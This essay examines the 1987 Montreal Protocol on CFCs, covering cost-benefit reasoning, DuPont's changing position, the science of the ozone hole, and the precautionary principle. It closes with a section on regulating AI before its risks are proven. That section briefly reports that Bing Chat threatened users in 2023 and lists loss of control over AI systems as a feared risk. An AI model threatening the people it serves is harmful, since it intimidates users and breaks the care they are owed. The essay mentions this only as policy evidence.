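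The study helped the American position survive, but it cannot explain why other countries took a similar one. If the United States cuts its emissions alone, it pays the whole cost and receives only its own people's share of the benefit, which is still about 65 times the cost. A country with one-hundredth of the people and emissions would pay one-hundredth as much, but its cuts would do one-hundredth as much for the ozone layer and benefit one-hundredth as many people at home. Its benefits would be only about 0.65 times its costs, so it would lose by acting alone. This rough estimate assumes that costs and cancer risks per person are the same and that benefits rise in proportion to the cuts. It suggests that small countries such as Norway, Finland and New Zealand, which supported strong controls, either expected others to join them or had reasons besides their own costs and benefits.

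Sunstein accepts some of this. He writes that many countries would probably have made large cuts only if others did, and that developing countries needed payments, partly because skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people. He also says he aims to explain what governments perceived, without endorsing any set of figures. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer replying to Sunstein, questions whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to support such an argument, though he mostly discusses climate change. Several experts at Leesburg similarly doubted that governments would succeed in matching the costs of ozone controls to the benefits, particularly because the benefits of preventing ozone loss were so hard to quantify. Few other governments can have had a calculation as clear as the American one.

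A deeper problem for the argument from self-interest is that most of the Americans who would benefit had not been born. Spending money in 1990 to prevent cancers in 2100 serves the national interest only if future citizens' interests count nearly as much as those of living ones. Sunstein concedes that the low discount rate implies some altruism towards future citizens, which is close to what Benedick admires in the decision. The projected cancers were also as unproved as the ozone loss that would cause them. For the United States, then, the argument from self-interest is largely the precautionary argument with monetary estimates added.

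### Would countries have cut CFCs without a treaty?

The economists Todd Sandler and James Murdoch tested a stronger claim, that governments did roughly what each would have done alone. They treated the ozone layer as a pure public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it and one country's benefit does not reduce another's.

Suppose that country i has income I, spends part of it on cutting emissions by an amount q at a price p per unit, and keeps x for everything else:

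Iᵢ = xᵢ + p × qᵢ

Each country benefits from the total cut made by all countries. A government acting alone takes the others' cuts as given and keeps cutting until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to its own people. A cooperating group would cut further, until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to all its members together.

If countries have the same tastes and face the same price, all those that make any cuts face the same Q and stop at the same x, written x*. The equation then gives:

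qᵢ = (Iᵢ − x*) / p

In the model, countries with national incomes below x* make no CFC cuts, and above x* cuts rise linearly with income. This cannot be literally true, because it implies that the United States and Norway have the same sum to spend on everything except CFCs. The testable prediction is the linear relationship between income and cuts, after some allowance for differences in taste.

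Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, compared countries' cuts in the late 1980s and found that national income and two measures of taste explained most of the variation. In their 1997 version, the taste measures were political and civil freedom, which had a clear effect, and latitude, which had a weaker one. They concluded that the cuts were entirely consistent with uncooperative behaviour and that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". Sulphur emissions under a European treaty did not follow the same pattern, which they attributed to sulphur falling more heavily on some countries than on others.

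The emissions data were a serious problem. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the figures were estimates used to fill gaps in the record, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. The method of filling the gaps also seems to have produced some of the correlation with income. If a statistician divides a known total among countries according to their national incomes, rich countries will appear to emit more, and to cut more when the total falls. When Wagner repeated the test with UNEP's data, the straight-line relationship did not hold.

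Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that they had used the data policymakers had to rely on at the time. This is a reasonable point about what governments believed about one another, but a weaker one about their own cuts, which they presumably knew better than an outside research institute did. Murdoch and Sandler also suspected that UNEP's data were distorted, because companies may have stockpiled CFCs before converting their plants, which could have hidden real cuts in the main producing countries. On balance, the original finding looks too fragile to support the claim that the treaty was symbolic.

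Even with perfect data, the test could not settle the question, because governments that cooperated and shared the burden according to ability to pay would also produce cuts that rose with income. Companies that reduced their output in 1988 or 1989 also already knew what the treaty would require. As Sunstein notes, it is unclear how many of the early cuts would have happened without that prospect. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and reached the opposite conclusion to Sandler and Murdoch.

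The growth in production before the treaty fits poorly with the view that countries were already restraining themselves. World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by an average of 3.5 per cent a year between 1974 and 1982, after consumers and several governments turned against spray cans. But Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, calculate that it then grew by about 6 per cent a year from 1983 to 1987.

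They suspect that some of this growth was strategic. A producer that expects a treaty to demand percentage cuts from a recent year has a reason to raise its output first, because a higher baseline would allow it to produce more later. They modelled the United States and the other main producing countries as two players, each setting its output partly in response to the other's, and allowed for national income and the price of oil. They found that these responses changed before the treaty in a way that raised total production. The evidence is thin, since the last period contains only five annual figures and the second player combines Western Europe and Japan. If they are right, producers acting in their own interest without a binding agreement were making the problem worse.

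### What the companies wanted

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and more than half of America's. For most of the decade after 1974 it opposed further controls, although it promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the business declined during this time. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFC propellants in 1975 and others followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk. After the federal ban, American producers had more production capacity than they needed. European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans, and the Americans lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. Real CFC prices in the United States stayed flat for more than ten years.

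In 1980 the EPA proposed to control other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of producers and users, to oppose it. The Reagan administration let the proposal drop. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, sued, and according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the EPA agreed in a settlement to decide on domestic controls by 1986. The effect NRDC describes is plausible, though it is not a neutral judge of its own lawsuit. American companies now faced possible rules that would not bind their foreign competitors.

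In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence using models and assumptions like those of the international assessment. They concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise above its existing level. Meanwhile, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 per cent would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted.

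In September 1986, about three months before the treaty negotiations opened, the Alliance announced that it would support international limits. DuPont, which had worked for the change, made its own shift public afterwards. According to Auffhammer and colleagues, Tolba later claimed that the Alliance's decision led the American government to support a freeze and then deep cuts. That probably gives industry too much credit, because the EPA was already arguing for deeper cuts than industry would accept, but the announcement did remove a powerful domestic opponent.

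European producers were still resisting. At Leesburg that same month, R.C. Knollys spoke for the European aerosol industry. UNEP records that he stressed the scientific uncertainty, doubts about whether substitutes would be available and safe, and the effects on small companies. He wanted an expert panel to set a maximum safe limit. When DuPont changed its position, European producers suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and the European Community suspected the same of American producers generally. In 1987 the European industry reluctantly accepted limits on world production, but only at levels that left room for some growth.

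Governments' positions reflected these differences. France, Italy and Britain led the European Community's resistance to deep cuts. Sunstein attributes much of Britain's position to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers, and to the foreign currency that CFC exports earned.

DuPont did not ask for the treaty that governments signed. It told Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Maxwell and Briscoe write that it publicly accepted a limit on CFCs but held that the science did not justify an immediate reduction. It wanted 20 to 30 years to switch to substitutes, while the EPA was pressing for 10. DuPont supported the 50 per cent cut because it expected stricter American rules otherwise and American negotiators assured it that the terms would not favour European producers. Shortly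 before the company decided in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, its chairman, Richard Heckert, was still telling the Senate that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions.

### Did the substitutes come first?

Pielke argues that technology made the politics easier. DuPont identified HFC-134a, later the leading alternative, as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Around the time of the signing, the company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". Pielke is therefore not surprised that DuPont supported regulation.

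Maxwell and Briscoe explain why the opportunity was attractive. CFC-11 and CFC-12 were cheap bulk chemicals that many companies could make. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Few competitors could follow, because each substitute would need sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of new plant. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of their products. If the chemical made up 1 per cent of the cost of a refrigerator, for example, a substitute at 5 to 10 times the price would add only 4 to 9 per cent.

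*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s, which contradicts a popular version of this argument, that DuPont wanted a ban because the patents were about to expire. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced the decision.

DuPont's conduct in the early 1980s counts against the claim that substitutes came first. If a promising molecule and a patent had been enough, DuPont would have supported controls in 1980. It fought them instead, and then stopped funding its research on alternatives when the threat of regulation receded. Heckert explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Maxwell and Briscoe, who stress the profit motive, agree that the market for substitutes depended on government intervention. Their evidence therefore does more to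 support than to undermine Benedick's claim that the treaty created the market.

Benedick's claim needs qualifying. Chemists had identified several of the alternatives years before the treaty, and by the time governments negotiated, industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. Negotiators were therefore demanding work that industry already knew how to begin. Companies lacked a reason to pay for safety tests and factories. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, finds that the Protocol's restrictions set off a substantial increase in research and innovation on alternatives, as one would expect if the treaty supplied that reason.

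DuPont also misjudged the market it hoped to gain. It had planned to sell electronics companies a replacement for CFC-113, but many switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. That took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. The company had good commercial reasons to prefer a worldwide treaty to American rules alone, but it was taking a risk and had not planned the outcome.

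### Public opinion, country by country

According to Sunstein, Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half in the 1970s, before the federal ban. He says they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is no great hardship.

It is less clear how much the public cared in 1987. At the Vienna session that February, the American delegate reported that the public in his country was growing impatient. He had a reason to emphasise this, since European governments were more likely to compromise if they thought Congress would otherwise impose its own controls. American politicians were certainly impatient. The Senate voted 80 to 2 that year for a resolution urging the president to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least 50 per cent, and the virtual elimination of the chemicals.

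The ridicule of the "hats and sunglasses" proposal, which press reports linked to Donald Hodel, the secretary of the interior, is consistent with this. According to Benedick, the ridicule came from people who already followed the issue, so it is weak evidence of what everyone else thought.

Pielke cites a poll from December 1987 and January 1988, after the treaty was signed and after news that scientists had found high levels of chlorine in the ozone hole. Ozone depletion ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. The ranking counts against the view, held by Maxwell and Briscoe and many others, that public alarm about the hole drove the treaty. It does not show that Americans opposed controls or would have minded paying for them, since people can support a policy without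 thinking that it deals with their most serious problem.

Evidence from other countries is weaker. Sunstein describes the public in most of Europe as relatively indifferent before the negotiations, and Benedick says much the same. Benedick and other American diplomats sent campaigners to Britain to prompt questions in Parliament, which they would hardly have done if voters there had already been asking them. British newspaper readers, at least, had heard of the problem by September 1987, when *The Observer* ran its headline about a cancer-causing hole in the sky. Canada, Norway and Sweden had followed the Americans in banning CFCs from inessential sprays, which suggests that their voters would accept modest inconvenience but does not show that they demanded a treaty.

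There is little evidence of public opinion in the Soviet Union and China beyond news coverage. Pielke, citing the UN's official history, reports that newspapers in both countries, as in Britain and the United States, carried very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985. Because the state controlled the Soviet and Chinese press, this coverage reflects what officials chose to discuss rather than what people thought. The count also ends in 1985, just as the ozone hole became news.

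### Who was behind, and who was not

The following positions date from before the final talks, and the last column compares them with the treaty's 50 per cent cut.

| Actor | Position | The treaty by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| American negotiators | Freeze, then cuts of up to 95 per cent | Weaker |
| US Senate | Freeze, prompt cut of at least 50 per cent, then virtual elimination | Slower, and without a commitment to eliminate |
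| DuPont, in public | Limit on production, no immediate reduction | Stricter |
| European Community | Freeze, then a cut of 20 per cent | Stricter |
| European producers | Limit with room for some growth | Much stricter |

The agreement therefore ran furthest ahead of European producers and the governments that listened to them. It probably also ran ahead of the public in much of Europe. Governments went further than American industry thought the science justified, but industry had accepted international limits before the negotiations began, so Benedick cannot say that governments overcame its opposition to having a treaty. The agreement was not ahead of the Senate or American environmental groups. The poll suggests that the American public was not urgently demanding a treaty, and nothing suggests that it objected to one.

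National interest explains these differences between countries better than it explains the timing. In 1982 American delegates said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Four years later their government wanted to eliminate nearly all CFCs. The country's exposure to skin cancer had not changed, but the projections of ozone loss had gone down and then up again, CFC production had started to grow, and the EPA had new leadership after 1983. One could reasonably reply that governments act on the interests they perceive, and that new projections changed the perception, but this makes the unproved science part of the explanation.

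Self-interest also does not easily explain why the European Community moved from a 20 per cent cut to a 50 per cent cut between April and September. Sunstein himself quotes Parson's judgement that the most important factor behind the 50 per cent cut was a group of activist American officials, who promoted an extreme position and held to it for months despite growing opposition at home and abroad. The American cost-benefit study helped them hold that position, and after DuPont changed its own, they no longer had to fight the largest American producer over whether to have a treaty.

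## What later evidence says about the decision

Six months after governments signed the Protocol, scientists had measured much of what the negotiators could only project. The results supported stronger controls than the treaty contained. They give weaker support to how governments decided, because nobody in September 1987 knew how the measurements would turn out.

### What the aircraft measured over Antarctica

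The 1987 expedition flew from Punta Arenas in southern Chile during August and September. Its most important aircraft was a converted U-2 spy plane that could enter the ring of winds around Antarctica at about 18 km, where most of the ozone was disappearing. The plane carried an instrument that James Anderson's group at Harvard had built to measure chlorine monoxide. The instrument added nitric oxide to air flowing through a duct, which turned the chlorine monoxide into chlorine atoms, and then counted the atoms by the ultraviolet light they scattered.

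On 23 August, as the plane crossed into the polar air, chlorine monoxide rose to roughly a hundred times its normal level at that height, while ozone hardly changed. By 16 September, ozone in the same region had fallen by more than half, and it now dropped along the flight path wherever chlorine monoxide rose.

The chlorine monoxide was there while ozone was still nearly normal, and the ozone then disappeared over the following weeks. That order made it unlikely that the flights had only found two bodies of air with different histories side by side, as a single flight might have. Other instruments detected little nitrous oxide in the hole, so the air had not risen from below, as the air-movement theory required. They also detected few nitrogen oxides, which counted against the solar theory. Since natural sources supplied only about a fifth of the chlorine in the stratosphere, the evidence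 pointed to CFCs. In its first statement, the expedition attributed the hole to both the chemistry and the weather.

### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont

The Ozone Trends Panel, chaired by Robert Watson, was looking for a change of a few per cent in records from instruments that had also changed over time. NASA's satellites compared ultraviolet light from the atmosphere with sunlight reflected off a metal plate. The plate had darkened in orbit, so the readings exaggerated the fall in ozone, including the 4 per cent loss announced in June 1987. The panel corrected the satellite record against ground stations, and used satellite passes to find sudden jumps in the stations' records. It then removed the effects of the solar cycle and of a roughly two-year cycle in the direction of the tropical winds, and calculated a separate trend for each month.

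The panel found that average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north fell by 1.7 to 3 per cent from 1969 to 1986. The winter loss ranged from 2.3 to 6.2 per cent, depending on latitude. Earlier analysts had generally assumed that the trend was the same all year, which hid the fact that the loss was concentrated in winter.

Benedick told the Senate that the report implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute". That is fair for Antarctica, but the panel thought only that the gases might explain all or part of the loss in the north. British scientists drew a similar distinction. Hansard (1988) records a minister telling the House of Lords that June that the government's review group considered it "virtually certain" that CFCs caused the hole, and that they were "also implicated" in losses elsewhere, including over Britain. By then scientists had measured ozone loss and firmly attributed the Antarctic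 part of it to CFCs, but they still had not shown that anyone had been injured.

DuPont reversed its position in the same month. According to *Additional Dates of Interest*, three senators asked the company in February to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused in March. Three weeks later, after the panel had reported, DuPont announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. Mac McFarland, one of the two scientists who had changed the company's mind in 1986, sat on the panel and could explain the findings to DuPont's managers. The treaty had already made the decision cheaper because it was due to halve the market. But the market barely changed in those three weeks, so the new evidence probably determined the timing.

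The proof came soon after the treaty, which weakens the argument that governments could not wait for it. Waiting until March 1988 would have delayed the signing by six months, and the first limit on CFCs did not apply until July 1989 anyway. Governments also knew that an expedition was in the field. But the proof came late in relation to the damage, much as West Germany's delegate had feared. Ozone loss had been under way for years. Chlorine had reached about three parts per billion, well above the level at which the hole had appeared, and nobody could bring it down quickly.

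### Why the models had missed so much

The models used in 1987 included reactions between gases but left out the reactions on polar clouds that led to the ozone hole. They also averaged over the globe or around each circle of latitude, so they could not represent a pool of cold air sealed off by winds. They therefore placed most of the ozone loss at about 40 km, while the hole formed at less than half that height.

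Over the northern middle latitudes, a similar reaction takes place on the droplets of sulphuric acid that are always present in the stratosphere:

N₂O₅ + H₂O → 2HNO₃

As over Antarctica, this leaves less nitrogen dioxide to bind active chlorine, so the same amount of chlorine destroys more ozone. Ozone-poor air also spreads out from the Arctic at the end of winter. The 1985 assessment had listed reactions on these droplets as a possible omission, but nobody then knew how fast they happened in the real stratosphere.

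The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided a rough test of surface chemistry. It greatly increased the number of droplets in the stratosphere, and in 1992 worldwide ozone fell to the lowest level then on record. Reactions on droplet surfaces would be expected to cause such a drop, unlike reactions between gases alone.

Benedick concluded that the models had probably been underestimating future losses as well. He added that holding chlorine at its existing level would have made the Antarctic hole permanent. For the hole to close, chlorine had to return to about two parts per billion, its level in the early 1970s, and the 1987 cuts could not achieve this.

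The concentrations, growth rates and lifetimes in the 1985 assessment give a rough idea of the shortfall. The table adds the chlorine in CFC-11 (three atoms per molecule) and CFC-12 (two atoms) to the natural 0.6 parts per billion. It assumes that every country acted at once in 1985.

| World emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 | Chlorine in 1985, parts per billion | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
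| Frozen | 2.1 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| Halved | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Ended | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Even this overstates the treaty's effect, because its cuts were slower, developing countries could increase their use for ten years, and other chemicals added nearly another part per billion of chlorine. Halving emissions slowed the rise in chlorine, but only ending them would reverse it.

### A treaty that governments could correct

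Governments were able to change course quickly because the Protocol let them adjust the size and dates of cuts for any chemical already on the list after its scheduled expert reviews. They had to seek consensus, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption was enough. An adjustment became binding on every party, including those that had voted against it, six months after formal notice, and no parliament had to ratify it.

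To add a new chemical, the parties needed an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. The Protocol could therefore tighten limits on chemicals it already covered faster than it could add new ones. Governments gave up some control over future limits in return for starting with modest ones. A minister who accepted a 50 per cent cut in 1987 also accepted that other countries might later vote to increase it to 100 per cent.

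The British government told the Lords in June 1988 that its first priority was to bring the Protocol into force on time, so that these review procedures could begin. *Additional Dates of Interest* notes that in March 1989 European countries and the United States agreed on faster cuts, but developing countries objected to the cost of substitutes and still cited scientific uncertainty. In London in 1990, the parties responded to the objection about cost by creating a fund to help pay for the change. The table gives industrial countries' compliance deadlines, leaving aside exemptions for essential uses.

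| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original CFCs | Halve from mid-1998 | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | End by 2000 | End by 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No control | End by 2000 | End by 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform | No control | End by 2005 | End by 1996 |

The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90. Because the controls were easy to revise, the 1987 decision should be judged by whether the first step was worth taking even if the danger proved small, and whether governments could quickly go further if it proved large. They did not need to find the right percentage at the outset.

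### The world without controls

Atmospheric scientists have since used models that include the surface reactions to simulate a "world avoided", in which nobody restricts CFCs. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman and colleagues, 2009) assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67 per cent by 2065. Severe losses near the poles lasted all year. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes in summer.

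In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) made a more modest comparison, limited to past years. They combined 3 per cent growth with recorded winds and temperatures. In their simulation, the Antarctic hole was 40 per cent larger than the real one by 2013, and a deep hole had opened over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011.

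The controls also limited warming, largely by accident, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, cites estimates that the controls will have avoided 0.5 to 1 °C of warming by mid-century. Several of the paper's authors worked on the Protocol for years, but the official 2022 assessment gives the same range. According to NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, the assessment compares the controls with an "extreme scenario" in which the controlled chemicals increase by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year.

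All these results depend heavily on that growth rate. At 3 per cent a year, production in 2065 would be ten times that of 1987. Output of the two main CFCs had been growing twice as fast just before the treaty, but it had fallen between 1974 and 1982. It is also unlikely that people would have kept buying more CFCs for decades while the ozone layer collapsed. Some countries would have acted alone, and manufacturers might have found substitutes later. The simulations are therefore good evidence of how dangerous unrestrained growth would have been, but they are a poor guide to how much of the benefit came from the treaty itself. The case for controls does not depend on the simulations, since even constant emissions would have more than doubled chlorine within 50 years.

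### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen since about 2000 by roughly a third relative to the level before the hole appeared. It cites the 2022 assessment's projection that, under existing policies, ozone will return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

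Recovery of ozone itself is harder to detect. The United Nations assessment of 2022 reported recovery in the upper stratosphere and over Antarctica, but only limited evidence, with low confidence, that total ozone had recovered elsewhere. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next assessment's executive summary as published and the full report as due at the end of 2026.

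The two most recent Antarctic holes show why a single year proves little. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes the large area mainly to an unusually strong and persistent ring of polar winds. The hole was shallower than its area suggests. Infobae's *La NASA monitoreó el agujero de la capa de ozono* (2026) gives the lowest reading over the South Pole as 105 Dobson units, the standard measure of column ozone, compared with a record low of 92 in 2006. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulations, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the chlorine levels of 2000. His estimate also comes from a model, but one based on chemistry that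 scientists have tested for nearly forty years.

Ozone in the north has been just as variable. WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin* (2025) explains that changes in air circulation cause most of the year-to-year differences and can hide the long-term recovery. Someone judging the treaty by a single spring's ozone hole could have called it a success in 2025 and a failure in 2026.

Some of the remaining problems come from the treaty itself. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that industrial emissions are still holding recovery back. Down To Earth reports in *Repair delayed* (2026) that these emissions and space debris could delay recovery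 by up to a decade. IISD reports that the parties postponed a decision on the exempt chemicals at their November 2025 meeting. The procedures for correcting the treaty still depend on governments' willingness to use them.

### Does a good outcome show a good rule?

The danger was real and larger than the models had projected, and industry replaced the chemicals faster than it had thought possible. These outcomes do not show that the governments of 1987 reasoned well, because luck also affects how a decision turns out. The decision has to be judged on what governments could have known then, which was that the mechanism was well tested, concentrations were rising, and the models might be wrong in either direction.

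The models' main error was to leave out reactions that destroy ozone, so they projected too little loss. The Würzburg experts had warned that a change in understanding could shift all the projections together, up or down. The shift happened to be upward, which strengthened the case for controls. If the missing reactions had protected ozone, governments could have made the same decision for the same reasons, and critics would now cite the Protocol as an expensive mistake.

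The forecasts about supersonic aircraft show how easily this could have happened. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that nitrogen oxides from a fleet of 500 such aircraft could destroy a large part of the ozone layer. The estimates then rose and fell as scientists revised the reaction rates, and by the 1990s, when modellers had added the reaction on sulphuric acid droplets, they projected much smaller losses than his. That reaction ties up nitrogen oxides, so leaving it out had made the models of 1987 understate the danger from CFCs and the earlier models overstate the danger from aircraft. Capable scientists using similar chemistry had made both forecasts.

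Congress ended funding for the American aircraft in March 1971, mainly because of cost and noise, several months before Johnston published. Britain and France built only 20 Concordes, so nobody tested the effect of a large fleet. The government research programme that followed taught scientists much of the stratospheric chemistry they soon needed to study CFCs. It would therefore be too simple to call the aircraft forecast a costly false alarm, but a government that had banned the aircraft to protect ozone would have had a much weaker case than it thought.

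One success is also not enough to show which decision rule is best. A government that acted on every alarming theory would have signed the Protocol, and so would one that carefully compared expected costs and benefits. Cases in which the two rules lead to different decisions would be more informative, particularly those in which the feared harm never came, but people are less likely to remember these.

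Even a good rule will produce many false alarms. In the earlier worked example, acting was worthwhile once the probability of harm passed about 17 per cent. A government that acted on many dangers of exactly that probability would be wrong about five times for every time it was right, and would still do as well as if it had waited. Critics who list mistaken precautions therefore also have to show that the losses from them were greater than the losses prevented by the precautions that proved right.

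### Counting the false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter of a European Environment Agency report on early warnings, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, to find out how common such mistakes were. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken precautionary action that later evidence showed was unnecessary. Most cases did not meet this definition. In some the risk was real, in others scientists had not settled the question, and in others nobody had regulated anything. Some were disputes about exchanging one risk for another.

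Four cases remained: the American swine flu vaccination of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, controls on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. The review is a good answer to anyone who cites a long list of supposed panics without checking them. It does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken, because the 88 were accusations, not a sample of precautionary measures. A fair error rate would need a list of all such measures, including those that no critic has attacked.

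The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. Scientists can rarely prove that a substance is harmless, so a mistaken restriction may stay in the unsettled group indefinitely. Once a government has removed the substance, there may be no exposed population left to study. The agency published the report to draw lessons from warnings that governments had ignored, and its contributors were broadly sympathetic to precaution. The count of four false alarms is therefore best read as a minimum.

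### The risks of precaution

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein makes a more basic objection to precaution in general than the number of mistakes. He argues that a strong precautionary principle, one that forbids any action that might cause serious harm, gives no guidance because regulation can also cause harm. A ban may remove a useful product, encourage a dangerous substitute or use money that would have saved more lives elsewhere. The principle then forbids both the action and the ban. Sunstein thinks people avoid noticing this because they concentrate on the hazards that come easily to mind.

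The swine flu case fits his argument well. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and stopped after reports that some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

Ozone policy carried risks of this kind too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not destroy ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Andersen and colleagues cite a projection that, without controls, HFCs would have caused up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of this century. The parties did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016, when they adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda.

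Defenders of precaution reply that few governments have adopted the strong principle Sunstein attacks. The Rio Declaration's version is much more limited. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) narrows the rule further. He would focus on avoiding the worst outcome only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The ozone case easily meets the third condition and meets the first fairly well. The second is harder to meet because refrigeration was a considerable benefit, although governments were giving up CFCs, not refrigeration itself.

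Daniel Steel (2014), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, answers the charge of paralysis more directly. He asks governments to apply the same standard of evidence to the remedy as to the hazard, and to reject any precaution that this standard would rule out. The warming caused by HFCs does not make ozone controls fail this test, because the CFCs that HFCs replaced also warmed the climate, usually more strongly for the same weight, and destroyed ozone as well. Sunstein accepts part of this reply. He supports precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also count the costs and dangers of the remedy.

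His objection remains strong where a government knows as little about the remedy as about the danger, or cannot undo the remedy. The Protocol allowed the parties to cancel the last CFC cut if the science changed, and they later restricted the substitutes. In 1976 officials could stop giving the vaccine, but they could not take it back from people who had already received it.

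## The dispute over acting on AI risk before proof

Governments now face a similar choice about artificial intelligence, and their advisers disagree about how much evidence to require before acting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective rules, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

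Some AI risks have already caused documented harm. The dispute is mostly about less certain risks that could be much worse: biological attacks planned with AI's help, very large cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer control.

### The case for acting early

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating AI can prevent governments from ever getting that proof. They were answering politicians and researchers who wanted to regulate AI only in response to observed harm. One was California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed a bill on advanced AI.

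In their view, the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on it. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can readily train a model not to state open prejudice, but subtler bias in how it describes people remains after training. A technology can also work well until it fails badly. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record.

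Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to apply different standards of evidence to substantive rules and process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with AI, such as by forbidding the release of certain models. A process rule limits how they do it, such as by making them register large systems, assess risks or report accidents. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, which may be costly and misdirected, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule produces the missing information. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, Britain had adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed let courts compare a developer's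 safety records with those of its competitors.

This is a good answer to the worry about entrenching bad rules, since a government can drop a reporting requirement fairly easily. It is a weaker answer to the danger itself, because if *Challenger* is the right comparison, better records may not be enough. Warnings existed there and people neglected them. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of extra paperwork practically negligible compared with AI's risks to society, which assumes some of what sceptics deny.

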